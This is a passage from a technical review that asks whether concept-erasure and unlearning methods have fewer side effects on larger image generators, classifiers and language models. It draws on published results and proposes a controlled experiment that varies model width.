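When the researchers removed objects, LocoEdit's score fell by more than 30 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B. UCE's score also declined steadily. BLOCK stayed above 70 on all the models, because each removal overwrites its own features and does not build on the weights left by the previous one. The researchers conclude that UCE and LocoEdit, which edit weights, degrade fastest on the larger models.

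FLUX, the largest model in the test at 12 billion parameters, does not fit this conclusion, because UCE and LocoEdit lost only 15 to 20 points on it. Models with higher starting scores can also lose more points. A model that could no longer draw anything on request would score about 50, because UA would be near 100 and the other two measures near 0. After a single object removal, LocoEdit scored about 76 on Infinity-8B and 69 on Infinity-2B, so the larger model could lose 26 points before reaching that level and the smaller one only 19. Much of the larger model's faster decline could reflect its better styles before the edits, which raise its starting score. Still, a drop of more than 30 points is severe, and means that the edits either ruined Infinity-8B almost completely or let some removed objects return.

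Small models also deteriorate under repeated edits. Wu and colleagues found that repeated SPEED edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 severely damaged images of other concepts, most of all when the targets were painters' styles. They report the same conclusions for versions 1.5 and 2.1. They did not test a larger model, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at ten removals, so we can't tell from these two experiments whether larger models deteriorate faster.

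### Methods built for small models

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the most widely used model in earlier research on concept erasure. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list 22 earlier methods and the models for which each method's developers provided tests or code. Nineteen methods cover the first Stable Diffusion family, five cover SDXL, five cover FLUX and only one covers Stable Diffusion 3. A poor result on a large model may therefore mean only that nobody has properly adapted the method to it.

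Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, records how each linear layer in the image network responds at every generation step, first with a prompt for the target and then with an empty prompt. If the two records are not significantly correlated, CeFlune treats the layer as responsive to the concept and retrains it. The researchers used it to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench from five models. These are the average shares of images in which their detectors no longer found the target:

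| Model | Target removed |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76.8% |
| SDXL | 74.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 96.8% |
| FLUX | 93.2% |

These rates measure erasure, not side effects, but they are relevant because an edit that removes less of the target usually spares more of everything else. The rates do not rise or fall consistently with model size. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2 have U-Nets of nearly the same size, but their rates differ by 20 points, while the much larger FLUX has a rate close to the smallest model's. Li and colleagues tested the effect on related concepts only in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After CeFlune erased Van Gogh's style from that model, the share of images that failed to show one of five other painters' styles rose from 6% to 23%.

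They also tried other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has about 2 billion parameters. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of images without the target, averaged over the six concepts. The second is the average CLIP score on 200 everyday captions, a rough check that the model still works.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
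|---|---|---|
| None | 14, 25.8 | 31, 25.4 |
| UCE | 69, 25.7 | 35, 25.4 |
| ESD | 86, 25.0 | 96, 21.4 |
| SalUn | 87, 25.5 | 93, 25.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 88, 25.6 | 98, 15.2 |
| CeFlune | 97, 24.6 | 97, 24.8 |

The larger model looks harder to edit, more fragile or easier to edit, depending on the method. UCE barely changed it. ConceptPrune, which switches off individual weights, removed the targets but severely damaged the model. SalUn did better on the larger model by both measures. The test prompts also favour the older model, because Li and colleagues kept a prompt only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn the concept in all five trial images. This helps explain why Stable Diffusion 3 failed to draw the concept in 31% of images before any edit.

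ESD's average combines very uneven results. On Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP score stayed at 25.4 after ESD erased nudity, but fell to 17.9 after it erased "parachute" and to 14.5 after it erased Van Gogh's style. Few everyday captions relate to Van Gogh, so shared features can hardly explain why erasing his style made the model fail on all kinds of prompts. Unstable training is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues had to adapt ESD to this model themselves, and better settings might fix the problem.

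*Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports a similar contrast on Stable Diffusion 3 for a single target, Snoopy. ESD lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.9, but it changed images of SpongeBob about as much as images of Snoopy (FIDs of 142 and 140). SPM and another method, CA, changed SpongeBob far less (FIDs of 35 and 30), but they hardly erased Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell only to 28.4 with SPM and 27.6 with CA.

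Evaluation tools can favour small models too. Kumar and colleagues first used a benchmark's style classifier, which other researchers had trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It recognised only 2% to 6% of the requested styles in unedited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and the two Infinity models. Kumar and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA, a general vision-language model, and checked LLaVA's answers against two people's judgements. The two people agreed that 89 of 100 images showed the intended style, and LLaVA labelled 84 of those correctly.

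Judging by eye has the same problem. *RASteer* (2026) compares sample images from several erasure methods on four models and finds the side effects more pronounced on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4, although their U-Nets are similar in size. On SDXL, the damage is especially easy to see because the unedited model's images are so consistent that a change in subject, colours or layout stands out. The same amount of damage could go unnoticed in a model whose unedited images vary more.

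### Same size, different results

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Infinity-8B both have about 8 billion parameters, but Kumar and colleagues found that UCE removed objects more effectively and with fewer side effects on Stable Diffusion 3.5. UA was 84% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 75% on Infinity-8B. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also kept 87% of its original accuracy on other objects, compared with 72% for Infinity-8B. This 15-point gap is much larger than the gap of about one point between Infinity-2B and Infinity-8B.

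FLUX has 50% more parameters than Stable Diffusion 3.5 and also uses joint attention and the CLIP and T5 encoders. With UCE, FLUX reached a UA of 87% and kept 86% of its accuracy on other objects, almost the same results as Stable Diffusion 3.5.

UCE edited Stable Diffusion 3.5 well, but in Li and colleagues' tests it failed almost completely on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model from the same family that is about a quarter of the size. Size might explain the difference, but the two teams also adapted UCE separately and chose different targets, prompts and classifiers. Running one team's version of UCE on both models would show whether size plays a role.

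## What happens when size alone is varied?

Among the edited image generators, Infinity-2B and Infinity-8B come closest to differing only in size, but their training data may also differ. Researchers have isolated the effect of size much better in image classifiers, which are small enough to train hundreds of times, and to some extent in language models.

### Forgetting photographs at many widths

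Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, trained classifiers at different widths and then made them forget some of their training images, a task called machine unlearning. They kept depth and training data the same. They used two standard classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 21 widths in each setting, and a small network of three fully connected layers at 13. At the narrowest width, 2% of the standard, the first stage of a ResNet has one channel instead of 64.

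The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 in 200 classes. The task was to make each network forget 200 to 1,000 of these images. Alon and Dar retuned five unlearning methods at every width and used three random seeds, for a total of 64,656 unlearning runs. Poorly chosen settings are therefore less likely to explain differences here than in the comparison of ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.

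They set two separate goals. For privacy, an outsider who sees the network's loss on an image should be unable to tell whether the network has forgotten the image or never trained on it. For bias removal, the network should stop giving the forgotten images their old labels. The tuning minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{util}}$$

where $S_{\text{goal}}$ is lower when the network is closer to the goal, $S_{\text{util}}$ is the increase in error on other images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

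Alon and Dar called a network overparameterised if it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images, and underparameterised if it misclassified more than 10%. The wide, overparameterised networks usually combined successful forgetting with a reasonable loss of accuracy. The narrow networks showed little progress towards either forgetting or limiting the loss of accuracy.

There were two exceptions. L1-sparsity, one of the five methods, failed at bias removal in wide networks, which had memorised the old labels. It trains only on the retained images, not the ones it is meant to remove, while pushing weights towards zero. Some narrow networks also did well on privacy, because they had memorised too little to leak much.

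Even before any unlearning, however, wide networks usually had lower error on new images, and they had more memorised material to lose. The tuning also allowed settings for narrow networks that gave a small gain with a small loss, so the strength of forgetting varied with width.

Alon and Dar also tested how local the changes were. They took 300 flat slices through the space of possible images, each containing one forgotten and two retained photographs, and compared the network's labels at 2,500 points per slice before and after unlearning. In wide networks, unlearning usually changed more labels near the forgotten photographs and fewer elsewhere.

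This differs from the clean edit developers want for image generators because "close" here refers to pixel values. Another photograph of the same horse can be far away by this measure, and so can any photograph of a donkey. The networks also forgot individual examples rather than concepts. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they forgot 200 of the 10,000 images in two classes and were still supposed to recognise both classes. Erasing "horse" from a generator means removing every horse, including those not in the training data, while keeping donkeys. The main measure of damage was the average error over all classes, which could hide harm to a few related ones.

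Memorisation also makes it hard to apply the result to generators. A diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly could only reproduce them, so a useful generator has to fit its training data much less closely than Alon and Dar's overparameterised networks, which were defined by their near-perfect fit.

### Room for a clean edit, but no way to find it

When a network fits all its training data, many other settings of its weights usually fit the data equally well. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that this makes it hard to define what forgetting should achieve. The original network already fits the retained data perfectly, so by that standard alone it needs no change.

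A model with two weights shows the problem. Its output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Suppose it has learned to output 2 for $(1, 0)$ and 3 for $(1, 1)$, which requires the weights $(2, 1)$. It must now forget the second example. Any weights of the form $(2, t)$ still fit the first. The last column of the table shows what happens at a nearby input, $(1, 0.5)$, that was not in the training data.

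| Weights | Retained example | Forgotten example | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −50) | 2 | −48 | −23 |

All three models fit the retained example perfectly, but the last one does badly on the neighbour. Block and colleagues therefore define the right result as the simplest model that fits the retained data. If simplicity means small weights, that model is $(2, 0)$. Training from zero on the retained example alone would also produce it.

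Standard methods may not find this answer. They change the weights in whichever direction raises the error on the forgotten data or lowers it on the retained data. At $(2, 1)$, both errors are at their minimum of zero, so their slopes are also zero and give the methods no direction to follow. Block and colleagues prove that the same happens in any model that fits all its data exactly, if an exact fit minimises the loss. A small random change to the weights would give the methods a direction, but raising the error on the forgotten example has no natural stopping point, so the second weight could pass 0 and continue to −50.

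If the neighbour is added to the retained data, the two retained examples fix both weights at $(2, 1)$, and the model can't forget anything. A third weight would help only if the forgotten example had a third input value that the retained ones lacked. Similarly, extra width helps erase a concept only when the concept has a feature of its own that the edit can change.

Block and colleagues' method, MinNorm-OG, alternates between shrinking the weights in directions that hardly affect the retained outputs and retraining on the retained data to correct any error. The researchers tested it on a small network that had learned a sine curve from training data that also included false points, all at a height of 1.5. After 100 passes of unlearning, the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve was typically 1.07 with MinNorm-OG, 1.85 with further training on the true points, and 27.7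 with training that only raised the error on the false ones. These experiments compare methods, so they don't show whether a wider network would have been easier to correct.

The theory is consistent with the success of Alon and Dar's loss-based methods on wide classifiers. The usual classifier loss stays slightly above zero even when every label is right, so it still provides a gradient. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that raising the error on the forgotten data, with a suitable step size, brings some linear classifiers close to the result of retraining. ESD also has a gradient to follow in image generators, because its training target differs from the model's current prediction from the first step.

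### Learning something new without losing the old

Fine-tuning a generator to remove a concept can damage other concepts, much as learning a new task can damage old skills. Several experiments on this second problem, called catastrophic forgetting, vary only the shape of a network.

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) found that width had a surprisingly large effect on how well networks retained what they had learned from earlier tasks. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) confirmed the benefit of width but found none from depth. This matters for SDXL because much of its larger parameter count comes from extra depth.

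Later work found limits to the benefit. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), wider networks did not forget less when they trained on each task until they stopped improving. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) offers a possible reason. Width helped only when it made a network "lazier", meaning that its internal features changed less as it learned new tasks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a benefit in the lazy case when training stops early, and cites a proof by Guha and Lakshman (2024) that the gains shrink as width grows.

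A 200-step ESD edit is short, so it may leave most of a generator's features nearly unchanged and benefit from extra width. A harsher method such as STEREO may change them too much for width to help. Nobody seems to have tested this on image generators, and training a classifier on new tasks is at best a rough stand-in for erasing a concept.

### Do facts overlap less in larger language models?

Editing a fact in a language model is closer to editing a concept in an image generator, because both often use a formula to change one matrix. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied ROME, a method that changes the output for a subject such as "Vladimir Mayakovsky". If $k_i$ is the vector for the edited subject and $k_j$ is the vector for another, the output for the other subject moves by this fraction of the edit:

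$$p(k_i, k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the entries of input vectors vary together in ordinary text. If the entries were uncorrelated and varied equally, $p$ would be the cosine for vectors of equal length, as in the one-word edit with UCE. A value of 0 means the edit does not move the other subject, and 1 means it moves both equally far.

Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Overlap appeared in every layer of every model. They compared sizes using kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, whose members share an architecture and training data. But halving every overlap would leave kurtosis unchanged, so a rise does not show that the overlaps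 shrank. Plots of $p$ for the first layer of four models are more direct evidence of shrinking, because the values are closer to zero in the larger models.

The effect on related facts is less clear. Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest values in the first layer of these four models. Each pair has two values because $p$ depends on which subject the edit targets, and the table gives the higher one. "At most" marks pairs that fell outside the top 20.

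| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
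| Nokia N70, Nokia N80 | 0.61 | 0.56 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

The most persistent overlaps may come from similar spelling, a simpler explanation than the closely related facts that Hu and colleagues suggest. They took each vector at the last token of the subject's name, and in every pair that scores 1.00 in GPT-J, the two names have the same ending, such as "-ovsky" or ".1". The next highest pair is Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, which have little in common except "2000".

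The last three pairs, each made up of related products whose names end differently, are more encouraging because their overlap nearly disappears in the largest model. This is some evidence that greater size can separate related concepts, not just unrelated ones. However, GPT-J also differs from GPT-2 in design and training data, and the table covers only the first layer. Later layers generally had lower kurtosis, which the researchers interpret as more overlap.

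Enlarging these language models changes the vectors that the edit acts on, whereas enlarging a denoiser leaves its text encoder unchanged. The closest comparison in text-to-image models would be a larger text encoder, or a model such as FLUX whose blocks keep updating the text vectors.

### Why repeated edits fail

Small overlaps build up here as they do in image generators. After $n$ edits, the output for fact $j$ has moved by

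$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own target. Later edits also disturb earlier ones, so the first edits suffer most. When Hu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J again and again, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it lost them. They ran this test on GPT-J alone, so we don't know whether the lower overlap in larger models would let them survive more edits.

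*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on the number of clean edits that grows with the square root of width, assuming that features lie in nearly perpendicular directions. By that rule, widening a model from 768 to 2,048 would raise a limit of 100 edits to 163, compared with 267 under the earlier estimate for random text vectors. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that more width delays the damage without preventing it.

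Overlap may not be the only cause. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's activations vary very little in some directions, so even a small weight change can overwhelm the normal signal there. In that case, widening the model would help only if it used the extra directions.

### Later tests on language models

More recent experiments directly compare side effects across model sizes, mostly by making language models forget some of what they learned. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger models had initially memorized the target text more strongly. Unlearning reduced memorization to a similar level at every size, and larger models performed better on everything else. This is consistent with cleaner edits in larger models, but they may also have been better at the retained material before unlearning.

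*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that the unlearning method SimNPO scored 0.681 overall on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.688 on one with 3 billion and 0.752 on one with 8 billion. Adding the paper's own technique raised the 3-billion model's score to 0.785, higher than the 8-billion model's score without it. SimNPO alone had removed too little from the 3-billion model, so the size of the improvement depended more on how well the method suited each model than on parameter count.

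A narrow edit can also be incomplete. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tested whether models could still answer questions about unlearned facts and whether they retained the same information in biographies. In larger models, unlearning suppressed more of the answers but left more of the biographical information intact. The paper takes this as a sign that complete erasure becomes harder with size. At every size, facts that appeared often in the training data were harder to remove than rare ones. ESD's edits were similarly incomplete, leaving horses in images for prompts such as "jockey".

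### A controlled experiment on image generators

No published experiment appears to have trained a diffusion model at several widths on the same data and then edited each version. *UNO* (2025) covers the editing part of this design. It edits a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels, replacing golden retrievers with either a similar concept (Labradors) or a dissimilar one (mopeds). But it describes only one model size, 675 million parameters.

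A fuller experiment could use three transformers with 12 blocks each and widths of 384, 768 and 1,536. Each doubling of width would roughly quadruple the parameter count, and the typical overlap between random directions would halve from the narrowest model to the widest. A fourth model, 768 wide and 48 blocks deep, would have about as many parameters as the widest one. These two models should have similar side effects if parameter count matters regardless of shape, but the widest should have fewer if width matters more.

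All four models would train on the same images and captions, with the same frozen text encoder. This would keep the angle between "horse" and "donkey" fixed, so any difference in side effects must come from the image network. A UCE edit alone would be a poor test, since its direct effect on "donkey" depends on that angle. The researchers should also fine-tune the same kinds of layer inside each model's image network.

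For "horse", the near neighbours could be donkey and zebra, and the distant concepts could be cactus and teapot. Mares and foals should count as horses. The targets should include both rare and common concepts, since the theory predicts that extra capacity mostly helps the rare ones. Researchers could control rarity by choosing how many training images show each concept. The choice of neighbours should also separate visual resemblance from similarity between text vectors.

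To compare the models at equal levels of erasure, researchers would run each edit at several strengths and choose, for each model, the strength that makes it generate the target 90% less often than before. They should do this for prompts that name the target and for prompts that only hint at it. They should also use the same replacement at every width, and could again use a meaningless target as the control for general damage.

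The experiment would need many more images than most current tests use. With 50 images of a neighbour that the model draws correctly 80% of the time, the standard error is nearly six percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference between two models with 80% power would take about 1,000 images from each. Each width would also need several training runs from different random starting weights, because two models of the same size may differ in how well they separate horses from donkeys.
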